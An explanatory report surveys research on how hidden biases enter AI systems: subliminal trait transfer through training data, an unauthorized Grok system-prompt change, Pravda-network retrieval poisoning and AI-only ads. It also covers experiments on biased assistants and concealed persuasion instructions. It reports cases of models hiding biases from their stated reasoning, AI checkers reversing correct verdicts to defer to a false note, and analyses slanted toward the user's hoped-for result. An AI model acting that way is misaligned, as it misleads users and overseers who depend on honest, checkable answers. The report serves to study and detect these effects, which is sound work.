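Developers often train a new model on text that another model wrote, and this can pass on the first model's traits even when they aren't apparent in the text. In 2025, researchers described an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a model to love a particular animal, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained more than numbers and trained a second copy of the same model on the rest. The second copy became more likely to name that animal as its favorite.

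van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it to politicians, whose effects were stronger. One student learned from the numbers of a teacher that favored Donald Trump, and it named Trump in about 78% of its answers. A student that learned from an ordinary model's numbers did so in about 0.06%. When the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell one teacher's lists from ordinary ones, it did little better than guessing, so a person who inspected the data would have had little chance of finding the preference.

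The effect is also erratic. Another model, Ministral, hardly changed, and for some animals the training made the student less likely to name the intended favorite. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA, a training method that saves computation by adjusting a small add-on instead of the whole model. When they adjusted the whole model, the effect disappeared. It also weakened when the student's system prompt changed. One student named the wolf in 50% of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training.

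The original experiments also found the effect in commercial OpenAI models, but Nief and colleagues couldn't test their explanation there because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its customer training service works. The teacher and student also have to start from the same model, so a company is more likely to pass a trait from one of its own models to the next than to a competitor's.

All these tests used strong preferences that a single question could reveal. They don't show that a slight political lean passes between commercial models in this way, but they do show that reading the training data can't reliably rule it out. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that mixing harmless examples into a data set can sometimes strengthen a hidden trait, so checking one data set in isolation can miss it.

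### The system prompt and the Grok episode

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other topics, such as baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). xAI acknowledged that someone had steered Grok toward a specific political topic by changing its system prompt without authorization and against company policy. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

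People noticed because Grok raised the subject in answers to unrelated questions. An instruction to prefer certain outlets, applied only to questions about South Africa, would have been harder to notice. A user who asked about land reform would have received accurate figures and working links, but mostly from sources on one side. To detect the change, someone would have had to compare many answers from before and after it.

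Velez and colleagues tested a discreet instruction of this kind. They built their own chatbot and told it to argue against each participant's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening. It could do this at most once in a relevant session. A second AI model checked the passages where it did, and the software deleted closing paragraphs that seemed forced.

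After eight weeks, the subject had come up in conversations with only 60% of the participants who had this chatbot, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to make it more likely. Participants' views moved by an average of 0.034 standard deviations. The need to stay unnoticed seems to have limited the effect, because most everyday conversations gave the chatbot no chance to bring up the subject.

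That limit may not apply to professional work. A judge's clerk who asks a research tool about a disputed point of law, or an analyst who asks for a summary of conflicting reports, has already raised the contested subject, so a biased system prompt could affect every relevant answer without changing the topic.

Publishing system prompts, as xAI promised to do, would let outsiders look for instructions that bias a model's answers. But outsiders have no easy way to confirm that the published prompt is the one in use.

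### Retrieval and the Pravda network dispute

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers, so some researchers suspect that its purpose is to influence AI systems. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Some of the answers linked to the network's pages.

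Later that year, a study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* challenged this account. Its tests of four chatbots found false claims in only 5% of answers and references to Pravda sites in 8%. Most of those references came with a warning that the claim was disputed or unverified. The study concluded that the chatbots mostly cited the network when they had few better sources, a problem known as a data void. On this view, there is little evidence that the network has changed how the models behave more generally.

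Differences in the questions probably explain part of the gap between the two figures. NewsGuard asked about claims it already knew the network had spread. Some of its prompts treated the claim as true, and others asked the chatbot to write an article promoting it. Such a test can show that a chatbot is vulnerable, but if a third of the answers to these prompts repeat the network's claims, it doesn't follow that a third of the answers ordinary users receive do too.

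The two explanations also suggest different remedies. If the network's volume sways chatbots, search systems should block or downgrade its sites. If data voids are the main problem, blocking one network may only let another unreliable page take its place, and publishing good information on neglected subjects would help more. Both explanations can be true, since a network that publishes on thousands of minor subjects will fill more of these voids.

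Li and colleagues' finding about crawlers suggests such gaps may be growing. Independent outlets have good reasons to protect their work by blocking AI crawlers, but if they also block the systems that search for current information, a larger share of the remaining pages will come from governments and others who want AI systems to read them.

The same researchers measured how retrieving state media changes a model's answers. They asked four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, in English and in the claimants' languages. Articles from a country's state media moved the answers toward that country's claims. English-language articles, which governments write mainly for foreigners, had the strongest effect.

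Retrieving state media lowered the models' agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 comparisons and raised it in 2, while retrieving Wikipedia articles raised it in 7 of 8. When the models received articles from all the rival countries at once, their answers depended less on the language of the question, but their agreement with Wikipedia fell the most. A mix of opposing sources may therefore make answers more consistent without making them more accurate. Wikipedia is a debatable reference for who owns a disputed territory. The four models also date from 2024, and newer ones may respond to such sources differently.

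### Text that AI systems receive and people do not

A publisher can also send an AI system a different page from the one people see. On September 10, 2026, TIME published *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, an article by Naomi Nix about chatbots' mistakes on voting questions. The version that automated readers receive has a long block of text between the headline and the article, sponsored by the Project Management Institute, which sells professional certifications. The block includes tables of facts about the institute and a series of questions and answers, one of which describes its main certification as "widely considered a valuable certification".

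Digiday reports that TIME produces these "agent ads" with Mobian, an advertising technology company, and that the two companies believe no publisher had done this before. Mark Howard, a TIME executive, told Marketing Brew that the ads let brands promote their products and counter false information that AI models may be spreading about them. According to MarTech's *Time's AI-only ads may be marketing's next frontier*, the aim is to shape what AI assistants tell people about brands. The article also reports that The Register, a technology news site, independently confirmed that AI crawlers were receiving different content from ordinary visitors.

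The software blog API Evangelist (2026) found a block of advertising on about a quarter of the TIME pages it retrieved. Other websites can do the same with aiMiles, a WordPress add-on that recognizes more than 25 AI crawlers and agents and adds a sponsored message to the pages it sends them. According to its description, human visitors will always see the original page.

TIME labels the text as sponsored, but the label goes to the AI system, so the user learns of it only if the model includes it in the answer. A voter who clicked the link to check an answer would find a page without the sponsor's text. The harm here is probably small, because advice about project management has little to do with voting. But a political group or a company involved in a lawsuit could buy similar space next to articles about its own dispute.

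Such text might also reach training data. Graf and colleagues found that ordinary web ads rarely do, because browsers load them separately and crawlers leave them out of the text they store. Agent ads are part of the page's text, so they wouldn't be left out for that reason, though a developer could filter them out by their labels.

### Which entry points matter most

| Entry point | Who could use it | Whose answers it could affect | What users could notice |
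|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator's staff, or an intruder with their access | Everyone who uses the product, within minutes | Nothing, unless the change is crude or the operator publishes the prompt |
| Retrieval | Anyone who can publish web pages | People who ask about the affected subject, especially in a data void | The links, but not the missing pages or text meant only for AI systems |
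| Later training | The model's maker and the suppliers of its training examples | Everyone who uses a product built on the model | Sometimes a difference from other makers' models |
| Training data | Anyone who can publish web pages, and most easily a government | Users of many companies' models | Sometimes a difference between languages |

Outsiders can most easily influence retrieval and training data. Training data has the widest reach, because many companies collect the same pages. Later training comes next, then the system prompt, then retrieval. Bias from retrieval is the easiest to observe, since users can at least open the links. Bias from any of the other three may leave no trace in a single answer.

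The system prompt is the greatest concern for a slight, deliberate bias. An insider can use it to target one subject, reach every user of the product and then remove the instruction before anyone investigates. Retrieval is the second concern, because someone without access to the company can exploit it and can target data voids. Later training is third, because it could produce a more lasting bias but takes more work and leaves more records inside the company.

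Planting training data ranks last among the deliberate methods, because the attacker can't control which pages a developer keeps, and later training may remove most of the effect. But training data is probably the main source of accidental bias. State media already affect models from several companies without anyone having to target a model.

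## Tests of how models weigh sources and evidence

Testers can use paired tests to look for a bias without knowing what caused it. These tests need no access to the training data or the system prompt, so outsiders can also use them to monitor a deployed product. Researchers have run them to see whether a model judges the same evidence differently depending on who supplied it, who is asking, what the user hopes to find, or whether someone claims to have checked it already.

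### One paired test from input to score

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 act as a loan officer and approve or reject 2,500 invented applications. In one test, each application had two versions that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. For an applicant named Miguel Garcia, the model rejected one version on the grounds that his debts were too high for his income, and approved the other on the grounds that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Neither answer gave religion as a reason.

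One such pair proves little, because a model can give different answers even to identical inputs. The tester therefore counts how often the decision changed in favor of each version across all the pairs. If religion made no difference, the two counts would be about equal. The score is their difference divided by the number of pairs.

Here the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 93 extra approvals in 2,500 pairs. The reported p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large by chance, was about one in a million. These figures fit roughly 226 pairs in which the model approved only the minority version and 133 in which it approved only the majority version. If each of those 359 pairs had been equally likely to go either way, about 180 would have favored the minority version, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. The count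 of 226 is about 46 higher, or almost five standard deviations.

The last step is to read the reasoning the model writes before its decision. Where the decision changed, the reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. A reviewer would have found an ordinary credit assessment in most of these files, even though the shift is slightly larger than the 3 points in the illustration with 100,000 cases.

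### Finding biases that the model does not state

A tester who has to guess which detail matters will miss any bias that nobody suspects. Arcuschin's team automated the guessing as well as the testing:

1. Software sorts the cases into ten groups of similar ones. A language model reads three cases from each group and proposes details that might affect the decision, without seeing the tested model's answers.
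2. A language model writes two versions of each case, one that adds or emphasizes the detail and one that removes it. Another model discards details whose two versions also differ in other ways. This check removed 42% of the candidates.
3. The tested model answers the original cases. If its reasoning cites a detail as a reason in more than 30% of them, the software drops that detail, because a reader could already see its influence.
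4. The tested model answers both versions of about 200 cases, then of more cases at each later stage. The software counts the changed decisions in each direction, and stops early if the result is already clear or a clear result has become very unlikely.
5. The software also drops a detail if the reasoning cites it in more than 30% of the answers where the decision changed.
6. A remaining detail counts as an unstated bias only if it passes a significance threshold, which gets stricter as the number of details tested rises.

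The researchers used this method to test seven models from 2025 on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. Most of the unstated biases shifted decisions by about 3 to 5 points, with a full range of 1.5 to 6. All the unstated gender biases favored women, and all the racial or ethnic ones favored minorities. The researchers also found preferences that earlier studies had not tested for, such as one for Spanish speakers in a job that didn't require Spanish. About a third of the estimates had confidence intervals that included zero, so the repeated pattern across models is better evidence than any single result.

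The team also tested the method on deliberate biases. They used the system prompt to instruct Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, to apply a series of biases without mentioning them in its reasoning. The method detected 34 of 40 and identified the direction correctly every time. But an explicit instruction probably causes a larger shift than a slight bias, and the method can find only biases that the first step proposes. It also can't distinguish a bias from a legitimate reason that the model didn't mention.

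### Who supplied the information

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate how much they agreed with 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and one from the French company Mistral. Each model rated every statement ten times, once with no source and nine times with different supposed authors, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

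With no source given, average agreement was mostly above 90%. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek's fell the most, by 6 points across all topics and 24 points on international politics, where Grok 2's fell by 14 and o3-mini's by less than 3.

The models sometimes gave the author's nationality as a reason for their rating. DeepSeek agreed 85% with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence when it was attributed to "a person", but 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China", explaining that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with a case for universal health care fell from 95% to 0% when the author was American, on the grounds that the proposal didn't match the American system. In these examples, the models seem to have rated whether the statement suited its author,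 not whether the argument was good. But reporters and intelligence analysts often have reason to pay more attention to a person who contradicts their own government's position.

In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) measured how much weight newer models give to a person's report. They ran 6,600 sessions with six OpenAI and Anthropic models, some at two levels of reasoning effort. In each session, the model had to judge whether colored chips came from a mostly red urn or a mostly blue one. A reporter, whom the prompt described in a few words, drew a chip and announced its color. Reports were true 80% of the time, but the model wasn't told this and had to estimate the reporter's reliability.

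Probability theory determines how much weight a report should get. Suppose 70% of the chips in the red urn are red, and 70% of those in the blue urn are blue. A reporter who names the color of a drawn chip correctly 80% of the time will say it is red with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 if it came from the red urn, and 0.38 if it came from the blue urn. A report of red therefore favors the red urn by about 1.6 to 1. If the model assumes the reporter is right only 50% of the time, the report favors neither urn, which is the same as ignoring it.

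The widest gap appeared in GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of the two OpenAI models, at high reasoning effort. It ignored 46% of reports from people described as Black and 9% of those from people described as white. When it did assess the reporter, it rated Black reporters slightly more reliable, at 85% on average compared with 81% for white reporters. An audit that left out the ignored reports would have found a small bias in the opposite direction.

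By contrast, GPT-5.6 Terra ignored white reporters somewhat more often than Black ones. Claude Opus 5 never ignored a reporter and trusted Black reporters slightly more than white ones.

Luna's explanations mentioned race in 65% of the cases where it ignored "a Black participant", often in a statement that race had played no part. Luna ignored "an Indigenous participant" in 67% of sessions, but only 3% of its explanations for doing so mentioned identity. Similar explanations also accompanied very different reliability ratings, so the explanations were a poor guide to what the model had done.

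Two obvious instructions made the results worse. At low reasoning effort, warning Luna that reports are not always accurate raised the share of reports it ignored from 34% to 72% for Black reporters and from 13% to 37% for white ones. When told to treat the description as irrelevant, Luna ignored most reports from every group. Feedback worked better in a 12-round version, where the model was told after each round whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the racial gap in trust was below 2 points in four of five configurations. Journalists and analysts rarely get such quick and certain feedback on a source.

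### Who is asking

A model can also pick up clues about the user. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added the same test questions to the end of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots. The questions covered medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, salaries and politically charged facts, and the correct answers did not depend on who was asking.

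The two models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, often answered differently for different groups. In some subject areas, the answers to more than half of the questions differed by a statistically significant amount between Black and white users, or between women and men. With so many conversations, though, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The largest average gap in recommended starting salary was just over $400.

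On factual questions about politics, both models leaned toward the liberal answer for women and Hispanic users and toward the conservative answer for older and Black users. On legal questions, the two models tended to be biased in opposite directions, so checking one against the other could sometimes reveal the biases.

The researchers measured the probability of "yes" or "no", or asked for a single salary figure, so the test produced no explanations to examine. The test also can't show which clues affected the answers. Some users may have stated their identity, and because many of the conversations were about values or controversial topics, the models may have responded partly to opinions the users had already expressed.

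### What the user hopes to find

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, gave 14 models a data set of simulated hospital prices and asked whether mergers had raised them. In the neutral version of the request, the user wanted to "determine" the effect. In a second version, the user wanted to show that prices had risen, and in a third, that they had not. The researchers also used a second data set that relabeled the hospitals as shops, and collected 2,160 analyses in total.

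The researchers had built into the data an average price increase of about 4.2% by the end of the period. When the user wanted to show no increase, the estimates from Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 fell sharply toward zero. When the user wanted to show an increase, the better models' estimates tended to rise. The researchers recorded each analysis's estimates and methods, but not whether its explanation mentioned what the user wanted.

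In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) distinguished changes in a report's conclusion from changes in its tone. They gave a model summaries of four invented studies, each with four different instructions, and collected 480 reports. A second model compared each report with the correct interpretation.

One summary described a real, consistent effect. With a neutral instruction, none of the 30 reports on it reached a wrong conclusion, but when the instruction was to be "as brutally critical as possible", 29 of 30 wrongly cast doubt on the effect. They objected to the sample size or to suspiciously uniform results, as a careful statistician might. An editor who had not seen the instruction would have little reason to suspect a slant.

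Some errors went against what the user wanted. Another study was too small to show whether an effect existed. When the instruction was to search for anything significant, all 30 reports on this study were wrong, but most of them stated too confidently that there was no effect. In a third study, another factor clearly explained the apparent result, and all 120 reports got this right, whatever the instruction. The critical instruction still made 25 out of 30 reports more negative in tone. Clear evidence may therefore keep a report's conclusion correct while the instruction still changes its emphasis.

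These instructions were blunt, but ordinary wording can also affect a model's answers. *FramingQA* (2026) reports that models answer inconsistently about the same fact depending on whether the question names the correct answer or a wrong one.

### A false claim that someone has already checked

Companies increasingly use one AI system to check another's work. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four models as checkers on about 980 tasks each, such as moving files or fixing software. The checkers could inspect the finished work themselves. The researchers then added one sentence to the system prompt claiming that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached a confident verdict, which was always the opposite of the checker's original verdict.

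| Checker | Accuracy without the note | Accuracy when a false note contradicts every correct verdict | Share of correct verdicts overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 47% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 67% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72% | 55% | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 51% | 28% |

Even a hedged remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the work overturned about 8% of correct verdicts. In a separate test on Sonnet, a note that stated a fault as fact influenced the checker much more than a note with a request to look for it.

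When the two Claude models wrongly reversed a verdict, they had usually found the right evidence and reached the right conclusion, then changed the verdict to match the note. They sometimes gave the real reason for the change. For example, one checker confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved correctly, then wrote that it would "defer to the expert's judgment".

In other cases, the explanation cited only the evidence. One task was to identify East Asian instruments in a museum, and the answer called an erhu a huqin, the name of the wider family it belongs to. Without the note, the checker treated this as a minor inaccuracy and passed the work, but with the note it treated it as a factual error and failed the work. A reader who saw only the second explanation would not have known that the note changed the result.

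Some deference is reasonable, because an expert's opinion is normally evidence and the checker had no proof that the note was false. Notes that contradicted a wrong verdict also led to some corrections. In another test, a one-line warning not to rely on earlier reviews reduced how often Sonnet overturned correct verdicts from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced how often Sonnet corrected wrong ones from 30% to 12%. It may be safer for a newsroom or an intelligence agency to have the AI system check a source before it sees anyone else's verdict.

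### Are the most accurate models the easiest to sway?

Allen and Peterson concluded that the models most accurate under neutral conditions are often the ones that change their conclusions most under pressure. They measured accuracy by how far each model's estimates for six hospital departments were from the true effects when the request was neutral. They measured stability by the percentage fall in those estimates when the user wanted to show no increase, so a drop from 4% to 1% counts as 75%. The pattern appeared in both the hospital data and the data about shops.

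One objection is that the prompt told the model to use the data to show the desired result, rather than just expressing a hope for it, so a model that is better at following instructions might comply more. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful model could change how it presents the findings without changing the estimate. That is a good standard for an analyst, but the test may still measure obedience to a direct request more than sensitivity to a subtle hint.

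The stability score could also exaggerate the trade-off. It measures change as a proportion of a model's starting estimate, so a fall of 3 percentage points counts as 75% for a model that started at 4%, but only 15% for one that wrongly started at 20%. Models that greatly overestimate the effect can therefore look more stable than they are.

Results from newer models support the claim only in part. In the tests by Brown and colleagues, Opus 4.7 was the most accurate checker without the false note and lost the most accuracy with it. But Sonnet 4.6 was almost as accurate and lost the least. Sonnet had an advantage on two of the five data sets, where it was checking its own work. On the other three, the note overturned 40% of Opus's correct verdicts, 41% of Qwen's, 22% of GPT-OSS's and 21% of Sonnet's. Qwen was the least accurate of the four on those data sets, so the most and least accurate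 checkers were about equally easy to sway.

More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. The two Claude checkers changed correct verdicts more often when they took more steps, while the other two did so less often. This may partly be because harder cases take more steps. In the urn game, Arnold and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort raised Luna's racial gap in ignored reports from 21 to 39 points, with the reporter's gender and status held constant. But Opus 5 ignored no reports at either level. An institution choosing a model therefore can't infer its resistance to pressure from its accuracy, in either direction, and has to test the two separately.

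### From test cases to real work

Most of these cases are artificial, which makes it possible to score them. The urn game is designed so that the reporter's description has no bearing on the report. In a real case file, a witness's job or nationality may affect what they could have seen or whom they might want to protect, so a tester can't declare it irrelevant. Real files also contain many cues, which may cancel or reinforce one another. A shift of 4 points in simulated loan decisions therefore can't be used to predict results in a court or a newsroom.

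The tests of source nationality and user identity used models from 2024 and 2025, which companies have since replaced with stronger ones. The false-note and urn experiments used more recent models and still found large effects. But the size and direction of the effects varied from model to model, even within one company, so a result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

None of these experiments included a person who read the output and made the final decision. A journalist might reject a slanted assessment of a source, or might never have relied on it. The journalist might also accept it because the stated reasons look sound, as the reasons did in many of the loan decisions and the overly critical reports. The shift in a model's answers could therefore be larger or smaller than the shift in people's decisions.

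## Experiments on people who use a biased assistant

A slant in a model's answers matters only if it changes what people write, believe or decide. To test whether it does, researchers give some people a biased assistant without telling them about the bias, give others a neutral one or none, and compare the groups. They often report the difference in standard deviations (SD). If views follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.2 SD moves someone from the middle of the population to about the 58th percentile.

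### Writing assistants that favor one side

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant built on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. They could accept the suggestion word by word with the tab key. The model's input included hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for society or, for another group, that it is bad.

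People whose assistant favored social media were about twice as likely to argue for it as people who wrote alone, and the assistant that criticized it had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterward, 45% of those with the favorable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Each assistant shifted the survey answers by about 0.2 standard deviations.

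Haste explains only part of the effect on the posts. The effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it was still clear among those who took four to six minutes to write the required five sentences. Only 10% of participants who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

Some of the same researchers then ran two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, *Science Advances*, March 2026). *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. One group wrote alone, one had an assistant that favored testing, and one read a list of the assistant's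 arguments before writing. The assistant moved people's opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than the list did. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions moved toward its position.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who used a biased assistant shifted toward its position, while the opinions of those without one did not change. Most users of the biased assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

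The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterward. Neither measure reduced the shift, as the senior researcher, Mor Naaman, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead researcher, gave Dolan three possible explanations for the shift. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or recall the arguments they have just used more easily. All three work through the person's own writing, so they don't require much trust in the assistant. That could be why a warning not to trust it made no difference. The experiments could not establish whether any of these explanations is right.

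The assistants in these experiments were also much more one-sided than a subtly biased system would be. When Jakesch and colleagues had people rate a sample of the suggestions, 86% of the full sentences argued for the intended side. A weaker bias would presumably have a smaller effect, but neither study tested different strengths of bias.

### Chatbots and decisions

Professionals are more likely to ask a chatbot questions than to let it finish their sentences. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Americans, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, talked to a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants used it to learn about obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder. About four in five began by asking what the subject was, as they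 might with a search engine.

On topics conservatives usually support, Democrats who used the conservative chatbot became more supportive than those who used the neutral one, and Republicans who used the liberal chatbot became less supportive. On topics liberals usually support, the liberal chatbot had no detectable effect compared with the neutral one. The neutral chatbot had already moved both parties in the liberal direction, which shows how hard it is to find a neutral baseline.

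In a second task, participants acted as a mayor and divided money among four services, then discussed the budget with the chatbot and revised it. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and added 5.5 points to veterans' services. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and added 5.0 to education.

The biased chatbots used mostly the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one, but they emphasized different aspects of the budget. The conservative chatbot, for example, talked more about security and veterans' sacrifices, and a fact-checker would find little to correct in such answers.

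A chatbot can also steer a choice among many options. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book to keep, and randomly designated a fifth of the catalog as sponsored. Of the people who used a search page with sponsored books near the top, 22% chose one, about the rate expected by chance. When a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 27% chose one, which was not significantly higher. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote those books, 61% did, and when they told it to promote them without letting the user notice, 41% did.

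In the group with the concealed promotion, only 15% reported any bias. The readers also seemed satisfied with their choices. When the researchers offered a dollar for the book, people whom the chatbot had steered kept theirs about as often as everyone else. After they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept them fell by only about 5 percentage points. But a poor choice of e-book does little harm, so these readers had less reason to be careful than a judge or an editor would.

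Most of this research measures opinions, which may not predict what people do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had chatbots try to persuade British adults to sign real petitions. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 13 and 20 percentage points compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

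The chatbot versions that changed opinions the most did not gain the most signatures. Filling the conversation with information worked well for changing opinions, but in the second experiment it was the least effective of eight strategies for gaining signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. A small effect on either opinions or decisions therefore doesn't guarantee a small effect on the other.

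### When an AI fact-check is wrong

People who use AI to check a claim may follow its mistakes. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw fact-checks from an early version of ChatGPT. It correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it confirmed three, was unsure about 13 and called four false, so all its outright errors were true headlines labeled false.

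ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered belief in the four true headlines it had labeled false, by almost 13 percentage points. They also raised belief in the two false headlines on which it gave no clear verdict, by 9 points. Overall, people who saw these fact-checks were no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Fact-checks written by people improved this ability by 18 points, mainly because readers believed more of the true headlines.

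ChatGPT rarely confirmed a true headline, so this gap may reflect its poor verdicts more than any reluctance to believe a machine. Current systems that search the web can probably confirm many more true headlines. But better accuracy wouldn't stop people from following the errors that remain.

A different experiment gives a rough idea of how much an AI system's bias affects its users' final answers. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI system's answer and could change their own. They changed their answer in about 33% of the trials where the system disagreed with them, and almost never where it agreed. At that rate, a bias that flips 3% of a system's verdicts would flip about 1% of people's final answers. Judging faces is quick and ambiguous,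 so the rate could be quite different for people reviewing a case file.

### Whether warnings help, and whether users notice

Warnings work better against chatbots that argue for a position. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to chatbots that were trying to change their political views. Some participants first read a short notice that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The notice reduced the change in their views by an estimated 48%. Also telling them which side the chatbot would take had no detectable further effect.

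The 48% figure depends on how the researchers combined their results. On a 100-point scale, people without a notice moved by 8.4 points on average, and the notice reduced the change by about 2 points, which would be a reduction of about a quarter. The 8.4-point average is very uncertain, but the notice helped on either measure.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found a smaller effect with a more political warning. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and had ChatGPT argue for the view most economists hold. People who first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party changed their minds 28% less. This group also wrote more and argued back more, rather than ignoring the chatbot.

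In this experiment, however, the researchers had told ChatGPT to stay truthful, and it was arguing against a false belief. The warning helped people keep that belief. If an institution tells its staff to distrust an AI system, they may resist its correct answers as well as its biased ones.

The type of assistant may explain why warnings worked here but failed in the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. People can recognize an argument and object to it, whereas a suggested phrase looks like help with their own sentence. Warnings may also be weak when people depend on the assistant to find things. In the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues told one group that the chatbot would promote some books and put a "Sponsored" label on each of them. This group still chose a sponsored book 56% of the time, not significantly less than the 61% without a warning. People who have been warned know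 that a recommendation may be biased, but they don't know which better options the chatbot left out. Similarly, a lawyer who knows that a research tool is biased still doesn't know which cases are missing.

Noticing a bias may not protect people from it either. When Fisher and colleagues asked participants whether their chatbot had been biased, 54% of those with a biased chatbot said yes, close to what guessing would produce. Their answers shifted about as much as those of participants who said no. But the groups were small, and people who notice a bias may differ from the rest in other ways, so the experiment can't rule out that noticing helps somewhat.

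### Eight weeks with a hidden instruction

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure that the subject came up, which may not happen in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues designed their field experiment, which used a hidden instruction on universal basic income, to measure how much difference this makes.

The researchers emailed registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and invited them to use a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5 and had web search, voice and file uploads. After participants had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version with the hidden instruction to argue against their view on basic income, and the other 1,738 used an ordinary version. The researchers paid everyone for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

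The researchers had assigned 632 of the people with the ordinary version to end the study with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view on basic income. They assigned everyone else a conversation about autumn. About 81% of each group took part in the final survey, which included the conversations. The researchers used three questions about basic income to measure opinions before and after the conversations.

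Eight weeks of the hidden instruction moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. On a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, the hidden instruction changed support by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, while the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

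Users whose chatbot had the hidden instruction rated it 0.12 SD more biased and 0.13 SD more likely to be trying to persuade them than users of the ordinary version did. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they trusted it just as much. The difference in perceived bias was about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale, which was detectable in the averages of about 2,000 people but would not have been in one person's rating. The consent form had mentioned that participants might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them more alert than ordinary users.

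### Why the two results differ

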